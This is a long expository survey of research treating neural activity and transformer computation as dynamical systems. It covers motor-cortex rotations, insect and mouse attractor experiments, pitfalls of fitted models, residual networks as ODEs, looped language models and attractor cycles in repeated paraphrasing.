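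Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, recorded enough neurons in reaching monkeys to try. They reduced the activity to a few variables and fitted a rule that allows only rotation. For two variables, the rule is

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂, dx₂/dt = ωx₁.

The state always moves at a right angle to the line from the origin, so it circles the origin ω/2π times a second. This rule described much of the activity, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement. The size and phase of the rotation followed from the neurons' state as the monkey prepared to move.

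The fit doesn't establish what generates the pattern, though many researchers concluded that connections within the motor cortex do so largely on their own. If one group of neurons peaks a quarter of a cycle before another, plotting their activity against each other gives a loop, whatever makes them fire in that order. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), for example, attributes the rotations to waves of activity.

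The moving arm also produces loops. During a reach, the arm's velocity rises before its position has changed much, then returns to zero by the time the arm reaches its final position. Neurons that receive signals about both position and velocity could therefore show rotating activity without generating the rotation themselves.

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility with a network that controls the six muscles of a simulated arm. The network has two layers of 500 units each and receives the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a delay of 50 milliseconds. In one task, a sudden load pushes the arm about 3 cm away, and the network has to bring it back. Kalidindi and colleagues trained one version with recurrent connections and another without. They also analysed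 recordings from monkeys doing a similar task. The recordings covered 553 neurons in motor cortex and 219 in the somatosensory and parietal areas, which process signals from the body.

The table shows what share of the variation in the rate of change each kind of rule accounted for:

| System | Rotation only | Any linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.54 |
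| Joint motion of the simulated arm | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Muscle activity of the simulated arm | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal areas | 0.49 | 0.56 |

So a network can show rotations without recurrent connections. The rotational rule fitted that network's activity better than it fitted artificial data with the same basic statistics, although the general linear rule did not. Even in the recurrent network, a linear formula predicted the rotating activity almost perfectly from the feedback signals alone (R² = 0.99), so a mapping from present sensory input to neural activity would have described this network very well.

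The feedback account also implies that the rotations should weaken if a task changes the usual relation between position and velocity. When the simulated arm followed a target moving at constant speed, the rotational fit fell to 0.13, with or without recurrent connections. The study did not include a test of this prediction in monkeys.

These results are compatible with the dynamical description. The network without recurrent connections forms a loop with the arm, and the arm's angles and velocities carry information from one moment to the next. The loop is therefore a dynamical system, even though the network's units have no memory of their own. It would be a mistake to attribute the dynamics of the whole loop to one part of the brain. Kalidindi and colleagues point out that Churchland's study had left open whether local connections or feedback produce the rotations.

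Feedback from the moving arm cannot explain all of the neural activity either. Complex activity begins in the motor cortex 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, and the model does not reproduce this early activity. *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* found rotations in the neural activity of monkeys that controlled a cursor by pressing. Changing the feedback delay altered the timing of small corrective movements but not the rotations, which the paper presents as evidence that the rotations are intrinsic. The delay result alone is weak evidence, because raising the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds in Kalidindi and colleagues' simulated load task only slowed the rotations from 1.60 to 1.42 a second. But the monkeys' limbs hardly moved, so joint motion cannot explain the rotations.

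The method finds no rotations in the supplementary motor area during reaching, so it does not inevitably produce them. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports that using a dynamical model to estimate movements from neural activity raised R² from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching, but helped little for grasping. Most plausibly, local connections, other brain areas and sensory feedback all contribute to the rotations, but recordings alone have not shown how much each one contributes.

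### Pushing activity in a fly and a mouse

Researchers can test whether a group of neurons sustains its own activity by stimulating some of the neurons and watching what happens afterwards. One of the clearest cases is the fruit fly's sense of direction. Neurons in a ring-shaped part of its brain have one bump of activity, whose position around the ring follows the fly's heading. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes how the bump stays in place when the fly stops and continues to track its turns in darkness. A ring attractor, the circle of fixed points that also appeared in the 15-task networks, would do both.

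Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in 2017 by stimulating neurons elsewhere on the ring. The artificial bump replaced the existing one and persisted after the stimulation ended. The result is hard to explain if the neurons only follow signals about the fly's surroundings. It fits a circuit in which neighbouring neurons excite one another and wider inhibition allows only one bump at a time.

Ring attractors can differ in wiring and behaviour, however. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the wiring of the fly and the locust and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition makes its circuit respond faster to turns, while extra recurrent connections make the locust's more tolerant of noise. It is also uncertain whether the ring is perfectly continuous. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex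 Suggests Computational Roles* points to clear jumps in the fly's bump and considers a set of separate stable states as an alternative.

The best evidence in mice concerns aggression. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a dynamical model to neurons that are active when male mice fight. The model had an approximate line attractor, and the neural activity's position along it correlated with the intensity of the aggression. But the neurons might instead have been following a slowly rising signal from elsewhere.

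*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these neurons hold the activity themselves. The microscope required the mouse's head to be fixed, so the mouse could not fight. However, the same region is active when a mouse watches others fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contribute to the line attractor do so in both situations.

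For each mouse, the researchers fitted a model with a slow direction along the line and a fast direction across it. They then removed the fighting mice and used a laser to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one direction. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity along the line decays with a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so 67% to 90% of a pulse's effect should remain after 20 seconds. Pulses along the line should therefore add up, while the effect of a pulse across it should fade before the next one.

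In eight mice, pulses to the slow-direction neurons added up. Activity rose with each of the first three pulses, then levelled off, which suggests that the line has an end. In seven mice, pulses to the fast-direction neurons pushed the state off the line, and it returned to about where it had been. When the researchers first moved the state along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither group had no such effects.

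The strong claim about dynamics needs this kind of evidence. The model, fitted to neural activity recorded while the mice watched fights, predicted how the neurons would respond to laser pulses that were not in the data used to fit it.

The wiring also mattered. When Vinograd and colleagues activated one slow-direction neuron at a time, about 36% of the pairs they tested within that group had a stronger connection than any pair that linked it to the fast-direction group. Across eight mice, the strength of these connections accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity decayed, but almost none of the variation in how quickly it rose while a mouse watched a fight, so outside inputs may drive the rise. In simulations with the measured density of connections, activity lasted long enough with synapses that act for about 20 seconds, but not with ones that act for about a tenth of a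 second.

The experiment shows that the neurons can hold a position along the line. It does not show that the position makes a mouse more aggressive, because the stimulation did not visibly change the mice's behavior.

### How a wrong mechanism can fit the recordings

Stimulation is so valuable because an accurate model of recorded activity can be wrong about what produces it. Imagine two neurons, with activity a and b:

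a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t) + noise

Suppose neuron b drives neuron a, but a does not drive b, and the activity of each halves at every step without input. If someone records only a and fits the rule a(t+1) = k a(t), the best-fitting value of k is 0.8 instead of 0.5, even with unlimited data. Activity in a then appears to take about three steps to halve instead of one, because k reflects the influence of b as well as a's own decay.

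Adding one earlier value gives a better rule, a(t+1) = a(t) − 0.25 a(t−1). Its eigenvalues are both 0.5, as in the true system, and no other rule based on a's past is more accurate. But if an experimenter directly raises a from 0 to 1, the rule predicts that a will still be 1 at the next step, when it will actually fall to 0.5 because b has not changed. A model can therefore predict undisturbed activity as well as possible and still be wrong about the effects of stimulation.

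Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed that the same problem can make a fitted model show attractors that the network doesn't have. They simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One has a line attractor, and the other is a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its signal to the next without holding it. They then recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five variables.

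Both models matched the recordings very well, and both had a line attractor. A common score for line attractors is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Nair and colleagues had treated scores above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. The model of the chain scored above 6, so its slowest variable decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest, even though the chain itself has no such slow variable.

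This happens because a long chain can't fit into a small model. If each stage loses its input within 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 stages can hold it for about a second, but a chain of five only for about 50 milliseconds. A five-variable model whose units lose their input equally fast can match the longer memory only if the units feed back to one another, which creates a slow direction. Qian and colleagues found that fitting did recover the slow directions correctly when the true network had symmetric connections. In nonlinear networks, fitting could add stable fixed points and repeating cycles that the original lacked.

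Slides for the paper list the studies by Nair and Vinograd among those that infer mechanisms from fitted models. The warning applies less to Vinograd and colleagues, because they also stimulated the neurons. Their experiment still may not completely rule out a chain, because if connections act for 20 seconds, a few stages could hold activity for a minute. The dense connections make this less likely, since neurons near the end of a chain would have few others to drive.

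Recording more neurons helps. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) calculates that with very sparse recordings, the reconstructed dynamics can vary greatly with the choice of neurons, even if the true equations are known. Knowing the wiring can help too. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known. A model without wiring information largely missed the influence of one population of neurons on another and replaced it with feedback inside the second population. When disturbed, this model oscillated where the true circuit did not, and its activity decayed at the wrong rate. Another model, given a list of the connections between the two populations but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of strengths and responded to disturbances much as the true circuit did.

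Even finding the right variables may not be enough to identify the mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron whose equations have been standard since 1952, and concluded that recovering the hidden states does not guarantee that a model has learned the neuron's mechanism. Stimulation can narrow the possibilities, and *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which stimulation identifies a model's hidden states up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift. One condition is that different hidden states always give different noise-free recordings. An unrecorded neuron can violate this condition if its state leaves no trace in the recorded neurons.

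Fitted models still have uses. Daniel Durstewitz, Georgia Koppe and Max Ingo Thurm argued in 2023 that a recurrent network trained on measurements from a brain can serve as a surrogate for it. Researchers can search the surrogate for attractors, run it for longer than any recording and simulate disturbances before trying them on an animal. The result of each simulated disturbance is a prediction that an experiment can refute. Vinograd and colleagues made one such comparison by giving their fitted model the same pulses that the mice received. The model added them up along the line much as the neurons had.

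## Is a pass through a transformer's layers a dynamical process?

A brain's activity changes from moment to moment, and a recurrent network's state changes with each new input. When a transformer computes one token, however, signals pass only once through a fixed series of layers. Some researchers still treat the layers as time steps and ask whether the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps for each token, follows a trajectory with attractors.

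### From layers to a differential equation

Each layer of a residual network adds an update to its input:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Now suppose a state follows the differential equation dh/dt = F(h, t). The simplest way to solve it numerically is Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant for a short time δ:

h(t+δ) ≈ h(t) + δF(h(t), t)

The two rules match if each layer's update equals δF at the corresponding time. Chemnitz and colleagues treat a network of L layers as covering a fixed time T, so each layer is a step of length T/L, and the network follows the differential equation more closely as it gets deeper. This equation is called a neural ODE.

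A transformer layer takes two such steps, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A model with 32 layers therefore takes 64 steps. In 2019 Yiping Lu and colleagues compared the tokens to particles moving through space, with attention as the forces between particles and the feed-forward network as an outside force.

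The form of the equation proves little, because one can write any function g as h + (g(h) − h). The updates also have to be small. For dh/dt = −h with a starting value of 1, the exact solution at time 1 is 0.37. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 0.35, but a single step of 1 gives 0. Steps of 2.5 multiply the state by −1.5, so it flips sign and grows in magnitude while the true solution decays. Large updates can also do things that no smooth flow can. For example, a single layer with the update −2h swaps the states −1 and 1, which a flow along a line can't do because the two states would have to meet on the way and would then stay together.

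If two neighbouring layers apply small linear updates δA and δB, reversing their order changes the result only by terms of size δ². Swapping neighbouring layers that make small updates should therefore have little effect. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that this holds for the middle layers of standard transformers, but not for the first and last ones.

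People who study circuits and features start from the same equation. Adding up the updates shows that the final vector is the initial vector plus the output of every component, so they can ask what each component contributed. The additive form fits both descriptions equally well.

### Do trained networks approximate a smooth flow?

The analogy needs more than small updates. Neighbouring layers must also have similar weights, so that the weights approach a smooth function of depth as the number of layers grows. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, tested whether training produces such weights. Most of their networks follow the rule

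h(k+1) = h(k) + δσ(A h(k) + b),

where A and b are the weights of layer k, σ is the squashing function and δ scales the update. The neural ODE requires δ to shrink in proportion to 1/L while A and b settle on smooth functions of depth. Cohen and colleagues trained networks of many different depths and measured how the weights changed.

| Network | Greatest depth | Trained weights in very deep networks | Limit as depth grows |
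|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 10,321 | shrink, but vary smoothly between layers | a linear differential equation |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 10,321 | vary irregularly between layers | possibly an equation with random noise |
| Convolutional, for images | 121 | a few stay large | no continuous limit |

(ReLU replaces negative values with zero.) None of the three matches the neural ODE, though the tanh networks come closest. On one dataset, δ shrank roughly as L to the power −0.7 and the weights as L to the power −0.3, so the whole update shrank as 1/L, as the neural ODE requires. But tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged, so as L grows it drops out of the equation, leaving dH/dt = AH + b, which can only stretch, rotate and shift its input.

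When Cohen and colleagues removed the irregular part of the ReLU networks' weights, the training error rose about tenfold. The networks therefore depended on this part, and it was not just noise left over from the random initialization. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), a companion paper, adds that the running sum of the weights can approach a limit even when the weights do not.

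Later work suggests that whether a deep network approximates a neural ODE depends a lot on how training begins. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), independent random weights with suitably scaled updates lead to an equation with random noise, while weights that start as a smooth function of depth, with updates scaled by 1/L, lead to a neural ODE. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) gives a mathematical basis for the claim that trained networks can coincide with neural ODEs at great depth. The networks it studies start as a trivial neural ODE, in which nothing changes from layer to layer. So a network can be built and trained to approximate a smooth flow, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and weights usually start as independent random numbers.

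All these studies concern residual networks without attention, many of them far deeper than any practical transformer, so they can't establish how closely a particular 32-layer language model follows a smooth curve. Even a perfect match would not mean that the model has attractors, because attractors require a rule that is applied indefinitely, and a transformer stops after its last layer. Each layer also has its own rule, so layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged. For an ordinary transformer, one can only ask whether a disturbance shrinks over the remaining layers.

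### Tokens as particles that attract one another

Mathematicians can avoid both problems by studying an idealised transformer that runs forever with the same weights. The best-known model of this kind comes from Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, so the model treats each token as a point on a sphere. Token i moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens:

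dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j w_ij x_j), where w_ij is proportional to exp(β x_i·x_j)

The weight w_ij is how strongly token i attends to token j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The more similar two tokens are, the more strongly they attend to each other, and β controls the strength of this effect. P_i removes the part of the movement that would take token i off the sphere.

With only two tokens, the model reduces to one equation for the angle α between them:

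dα/dt = −2 sin α / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos α)))

The right side is negative for every angle between 0° and 180°, so the tokens approach each other. Exactly opposite tokens stay where they are, but this fixed point is unstable. If β is 1 and the tokens start at a right angle, the angle initially shrinks at about 31° per unit of time and falls below 10° after about three units. If β is 10, it initially shrinks at only about 0.005° per unit.

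Larger groups behave similarly. On a sphere in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. When β is large, the tokens can first form several clusters that take a very long time to merge. If one layer counts as roughly one unit of time, a real network with a large β would reach its last layer long before the clusters merged.

The model is this clear because it leaves out most of a transformer. It has no feed-forward networks and only one attention head, while real layers have many. In its simplest version, the identity matrix replaces the trained matrices that determine how much tokens attend to each other and what information passes between them. Every token also attends to every other token, whereas in most language models a token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

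These omissions matter, because the tokens repel each other if we reverse the sign of what they pass on. If all the tokens in a language model did merge, the language model would predict the same next token at every position. The simplified model therefore shows a tendency of attention that trained weights may have to counteract, but we can't learn from it what a particular trained network does with a sentence.

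### Attention as one step of an associative memory

In 1982 John Hopfield described a recurrent network that stores patterns as attractors. Given a damaged pattern, it updates its state until it reaches the nearest stored one. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that attention has the same form as one update of a modern version of this network. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the current state is ξ, the update is

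ξ_new = Σ_j p_j x_j, where p_j is proportional to exp(β x_j·ξ) and the p_j add up to 1.

In a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. Attention compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, then averages those tokens' values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. The query corresponds to the state ξ and the keys to the stored patterns. The Hopfield network has no counterpart to the values, since it averages the stored patterns themselves.

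When the network stores just two patterns, the numbers +1 and −1, the update simplifies to ξ_new = tanh(βξ). This is the same as the single tanh unit without input, with β as its feedback strength. Above the bifurcation at β = 1, the network can recall either pattern, but below it the network can only return a useless average of the two.

How close one update brings the state to its final value depends on β and the starting state. With β = 2 and a starting state of 0.1, the state is 0.20 after one update and 0.94 after five, and it settles near 0.96. An observer who saw only the first update could not tell where the state would settle. With β = 10 and a starting state of 0.5, a single update reaches 0.9999. Ramsauer and colleagues also found that one update is nearly enough when the stored patterns are well separated. So an attention head can sometimes nearly complete recall in one step.

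One attention step resembles an update in a Hopfield network, but that doesn't make the stored patterns attractors of the transformer. An attention layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing the state with it, and the next layer compares new queries with new keys. The keys also come from the text that the model is currently reading, so most of the stored patterns exist only while it reads that text. To predict that a disturbed state will return, one would have to show that the layers together bring it back.

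### Disturbing the layers of a trained model

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for such a return in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's vector. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the last token's vector before each attention and feed-forward step.

The vector changed fairly gradually in some respects. Across passages, the values of most units (the individual numbers in the vector) at one step correlated strongly with their values at the next. These correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. But the steps also got longer, especially in the last third of the network, and individual units often changed direction abruptly, unlike in an Euler approximation with small, smooth steps.

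Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across layers. The paths made about 10.7 turns on average, or one every three layers, compared with about zero when the layer order was shuffled. Fernando and Guitchounts liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits. But as with the rotations in motor cortex, there may be a simpler explanation, because anything that rises and falls traces loops when plotted against its own rate of change. A periodic orbit also requires a rule that would return the system to the same states, and each of these layers has a different rule.

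In their most relevant experiment, they found the two directions that account for most of the variation in the state vector, moved the state to points on a grid in that plane, and followed it through the next 12 steps. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned fairly reliably toward their original path. Those moved at layer 0 often ended up far away, and the results at layer 31 were even worse. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but these results suggest it is in the middle layers.

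The failure to recover at layer 31 is not very informative, because the last layer leaves almost no steps in which to recover. The recovery in the middle layers is more interesting, but it was tested on only one prompt ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."). The 1,000 passages also followed similar paths through the plane, so a disturbed state may have returned to a path that nearly all texts share without regaining the information that distinguishes this prompt from others. Checking whether the model still predicts the right next token after the state returns would test this. The disturbances were also large and artificial, as Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge, and smaller ones might have different effects.

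*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) seems to contradict the idea of attractors. It reports that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters "zig-zag" as they reason, instead of flowing smoothly toward an attractor. Anderson measured the cosine of the angle between successive changes of state, which is 1 if the state keeps going in the same direction and −1 if it reverses. The average cosine was between −0.40 and −0.42 in law, science, mathematics and programming.

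But Anderson measured the state in the last layer from one token to the next, while Fernando and Guitchounts followed a single token from layer to layer. Both findings could be true, because they concern different kinds of time. (Whether text generation has attractors is a separate question, about the token loop.)

The value of −0.4 is also less surprising than it looks, because the expected cosine is about −0.5 even for independent states in many dimensions. The change from state 1 to state 2 and the change from state 2 to state 3 both involve state 2, but with opposite signs. If state 2 happens to be unusually high, the first change tends to be up and the second tends to be down. If each state has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before, and the correlation falls geometrically with the number of steps between states, the expected cosine is −0.4.

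So the result may mean only that successive tokens put the last layer into rather different states, as one would expect when successive words differ. Anderson suggests that the zigzag reflects attention and feed-forward steps pushing in opposite directions. Measurements at the same point in the last layer can't show this, because both steps have already happened by then. Recording the state before and after each step within a layer would test it better.

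### Models that repeat the same layers

A transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly avoids the problems with describing an ordinary transformer as a dynamical system. It applies the same rule on every pass, and it can run for any number of passes. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) lists the Universal Transformer and deep equilibrium models, both from 2019, among the early examples of such models.

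A deep equilibrium model uses a solver to search directly for a fixed point, a state h* that satisfies h* = f(h*, x) for the input x, instead of running its layers until they settle. For the tanh unit with w = 0.5 and a constant input of 1, a solver would return about 0.90, the same value the unit reaches when it runs. With w = 2 and no input, however, the solver might return zero, an unstable fixed point that the running unit would leave after the slightest disturbance.

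Geiping and colleagues built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Two layers first turn the text into a set of vectors, e. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, starting from a random state s₀:

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model contains only eight. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of about 32 so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

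The block receives the text again, as e, on every loop, so each text can have its own fixed point. The tanh unit behaves similarly. With w = 0.5, its starting state has no lasting effect, but a constant input of 1 holds it at 0.90 and a constant input of −1 holds it at −0.90. Because the block's starting state is random, it helps for each text to have only one attractor, since otherwise the answer could depend on the starting state.

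Most of Huginn's states settle, but Geiping and colleagues also saw some that kept circling, which they called orbits, and others that kept drifting, which they called sliders. They linked orbits to prompts that require numerical reasoning. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* measured how common such states are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without a system prompt (introductory instructions to the model), about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used when they found orbits, the figure was 0.14%. These numbers depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye, but if orbits were Huginn's normal way of handling numbers, they should be much more common than this in mathematics problems.

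The same study compared four looped models over 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. At a fixed point, each layer in the block still changes the state, but it makes the same change on every loop. The state therefore follows a closed cycle through the layers and is the same at the end of every loop.

Ouro doesn't receive the text again on each loop, which probably explains part of the difference. For models that do not rescale the residual stream between layers, the study splits the rule into a linear part and the rest:

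x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + (nonlinear terms)

If we ignore the nonlinear terms, disturbances die out when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without the repeated input, A is the identity and its spectral radius is 1, so disturbances persist. The looped Llama had a measured spectral radius of 0.48. Ouro rescales its stream, so this calculation doesn't strictly apply to it. In tests on untrained networks, Ouro's way of rescaling caused instability even when the networks received the text on every loop.

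### Predicting what happens on extra loops

One experiment in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* comes close to isolating the effect of the dynamics. The researchers trained small models that differed in little besides their spectral radius, which was fixed at values from 0.25 to 1. The models ran for at most 16 loops during training. When the researchers ran them for up to 128 loops, the model with a spectral radius of 0.25 stayed stable. In the model with a spectral radius of 1, the residual stream kept growing and next-token predictions got worse.

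Here the dynamical description predicts how the model will behave on loops beyond those used in training, which a table of its outputs during training would not contain. In Ouro, Parcae and the looped Llama, each loop repeats a sequence of stages similar to the one that a comparable ordinary transformer goes through once, such as mixing information between tokens and later refining the prediction. (Huginn is an exception, since its pattern of mixing does not resemble that of any known ordinary transformer.) Ouro and the looped Llama both have well-organised stages on the loops used in training, but on later loops the stages drift in Ouro and remain the same in the looped Llama. Circuits can explain what the layers do on loop 4, but one needs to know about stability to predict whether they will still do it on loop 100.

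However, a stable model can still give wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers, using four loops. They compared different places to normalise the vectors, or rescale them to a standard size. If the layer normalises only the input to each update, nothing limits the sum of the state and the update, and the state grows until the answers are wrong. If the layer also normalises the sum, the state stays bounded and settles at an attractor, but often one that gives wrong answers.

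Yang and colleagues therefore trained for both accuracy and stability. They randomly varied the number of loops and penalized a large spectral radius of the Jacobian matrix. Calculating all the eigenvalues of such a large matrix would be far too slow, so they estimated the spectral radius by multiplying a vector by the matrix once. This multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

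On GSM8K, Ouro's score after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak. With the new training method, the drop was 8.26% and the peak was 4.01% higher. A quantity from stability theory therefore helped improve a language model, although the penalty did not fully prevent the drop. The method also uses a random number of loops, so the gain isn't due to the penalty alone.

Fixed points can also save computation. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that once a state is near a fixed point, further loops barely change it. A model can then stop early, or reuse one loop's stored keys and values in another loop with almost no loss.

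Supporters of looped models hope that the models can reason internally, one step per loop, without writing the steps down. But if the state has nearly stopped changing after a few loops, later loops can't be adding many steps. In Huginn, the representations became more useful for answering multiple-choice questions over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought as mixed and dependent on depth. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* leaves open whether settling at a fixed point helps a model reason or limits it.

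## Does text generation have attractors and chaos?

A looped transformer repeats a few of its layers, but every language model that writes text repeats its whole network, once for each new token. The state of this token loop is the text in the context window, the stretch of tokens the model can read at once. When the window is full, the program that picks the tokens drops the oldest one to make room for each new one. The rule stays the same at every step and can run indefinitely, so we can ask whether this system has attractors or chaos.

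### What a finite set of texts rules out

Suppose the program always picks the most probable token and never stops. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens, there are Vᴷ possible full windows, so after that many steps some window must recur. The same window always leads to the same next token, so from then on the text repeats in a cycle. A chaotic trajectory never repeats, so this text can't be chaotic in the strict sense.

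In practice, this limit hardly matters. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible full windows. A rule that assigned next tokens arbitrarily would typically run for around 10⁴⁸¹⁴ steps, the square root of that number, before repeating a window. If a model starts looping after a few hundred tokens, the cause is what it has learned, not the finite number of windows. The same limit applies to any computer simulation of the Lorenz system, because computers store numbers with finite precision, but it is still useful to call the simulation chaotic.

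A more serious problem is that a Lyapunov exponent describes how arbitrarily small differences grow, but two different texts differ by at least one whole token. Each step adds only one token, so the number of positions where two windows differ can grow by at most one per step, which is not exponential. Exponential growth is possible only in something continuous, such as the activity inside the network.

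Most programs pick tokens partly at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes the choice more random by giving unlikely tokens a better chance. The text then follows a Markov chain, a process in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that this chain has a unique stationary distribution, meaning that each text has a long-run frequency that does not depend on the prompt. The network gives every token a probability above zero, so any full window can lead to any other within K steps. Strictly speaking, the process therefore cannot stay within any smaller group of texts forever.

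Real systems often break the assumptions behind this result. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if the process stays at the end-of-text marker once it appears, it can't reach any other state. Many programs also set the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, which may make some texts unreachable from others. That would violate one of the conditions that *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives for a unique stationary distribution in simpler text models.

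Even when the assumptions hold, the prompt's influence may take far too long to fade. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on sequences of 0s and 1s, with a window of three tokens. It needed about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps. For a model the size of GPT-3, their formula guarantees convergence only after more than 10⁹⁶³⁰ tokens.

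A group of texts can therefore act like an attractor for a long time, but not forever. For example, a model might write in either a formal or a casual style, with a 0.1% chance of switching at each token. In the long run, it would spend half its time in each style, however it started. But after 200 tokens, 82% of its texts would not have switched styles even once. Over finite times, we can reasonably call a group of texts an attractor if the process reaches it from many different starting texts, stays there for a long time and returns after a small disturbance. Staying for a long time is not enough, since the two styles in this example would persist even if nothing pulled a text back to them.

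### Loops and repeated paraphrasing

The simplest candidate for an attractor is a repeating loop of text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* shows GPT-2 continuing one prompt for 576 tokens at three temperatures. At 0.3 it fell into a loop of 19 tokens, at 0.9 it wrote coherent text, and at 1.6 it wrote incoherent text. Tokens were still chosen partly at random at 0.3, so the loop must be fairly stable against unlikely choices. But a single prompt can't show how many starting texts lead to it.

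Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a larger loop, in which each step rewrites the whole text. A model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, for 15 rounds in total. They used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, and ran further tests on 300 paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. At each round, they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one.

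One might expect the wording to drift further and further from the original. Instead, it usually began to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched back and forth between saying that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection". To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the share of a text that one has to change to turn it into another, and calculated

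τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. A score of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, but comparisons of all the rounds with one another showed that odd rounds resembled odd rounds and even rounds resembled even ones.

The instruction to paraphrase helps explain the cycle because it rules out returning the same text. A model therefore can't settle at a fixed point, and the simplest remaining pattern is to alternate between two wordings. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the period rose from two to three. Someone who knew the input-output function, meaning the model's usual paraphrase of every sentence, could have predicted all this. But a test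 of a single paraphrase would miss both the cycle and the loss of variety.

The evidence for convergence is good in one respect, since a thousand different sentences led to similar behaviour. They did not lead to the same cycle, because each paraphrase has to preserve the meaning of the original sentence. To map a basin of attraction, one would have to start from many wordings of the same sentence and check whether they end up cycling between the same two versions.

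Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of each text after every round. Without edits, τ was 0.77. It fell to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words and to 0.62 when they swapped words. The cycle also persisted when they switched randomly among four prompts and among four models. These results are the strongest evidence that generated text returns to a pattern after a disturbance, although repeated edits show only that the pattern resists constant interference. A single edit followed by several rounds without edits would show whether the text returns to its old cycle or settles into a new one nearby.

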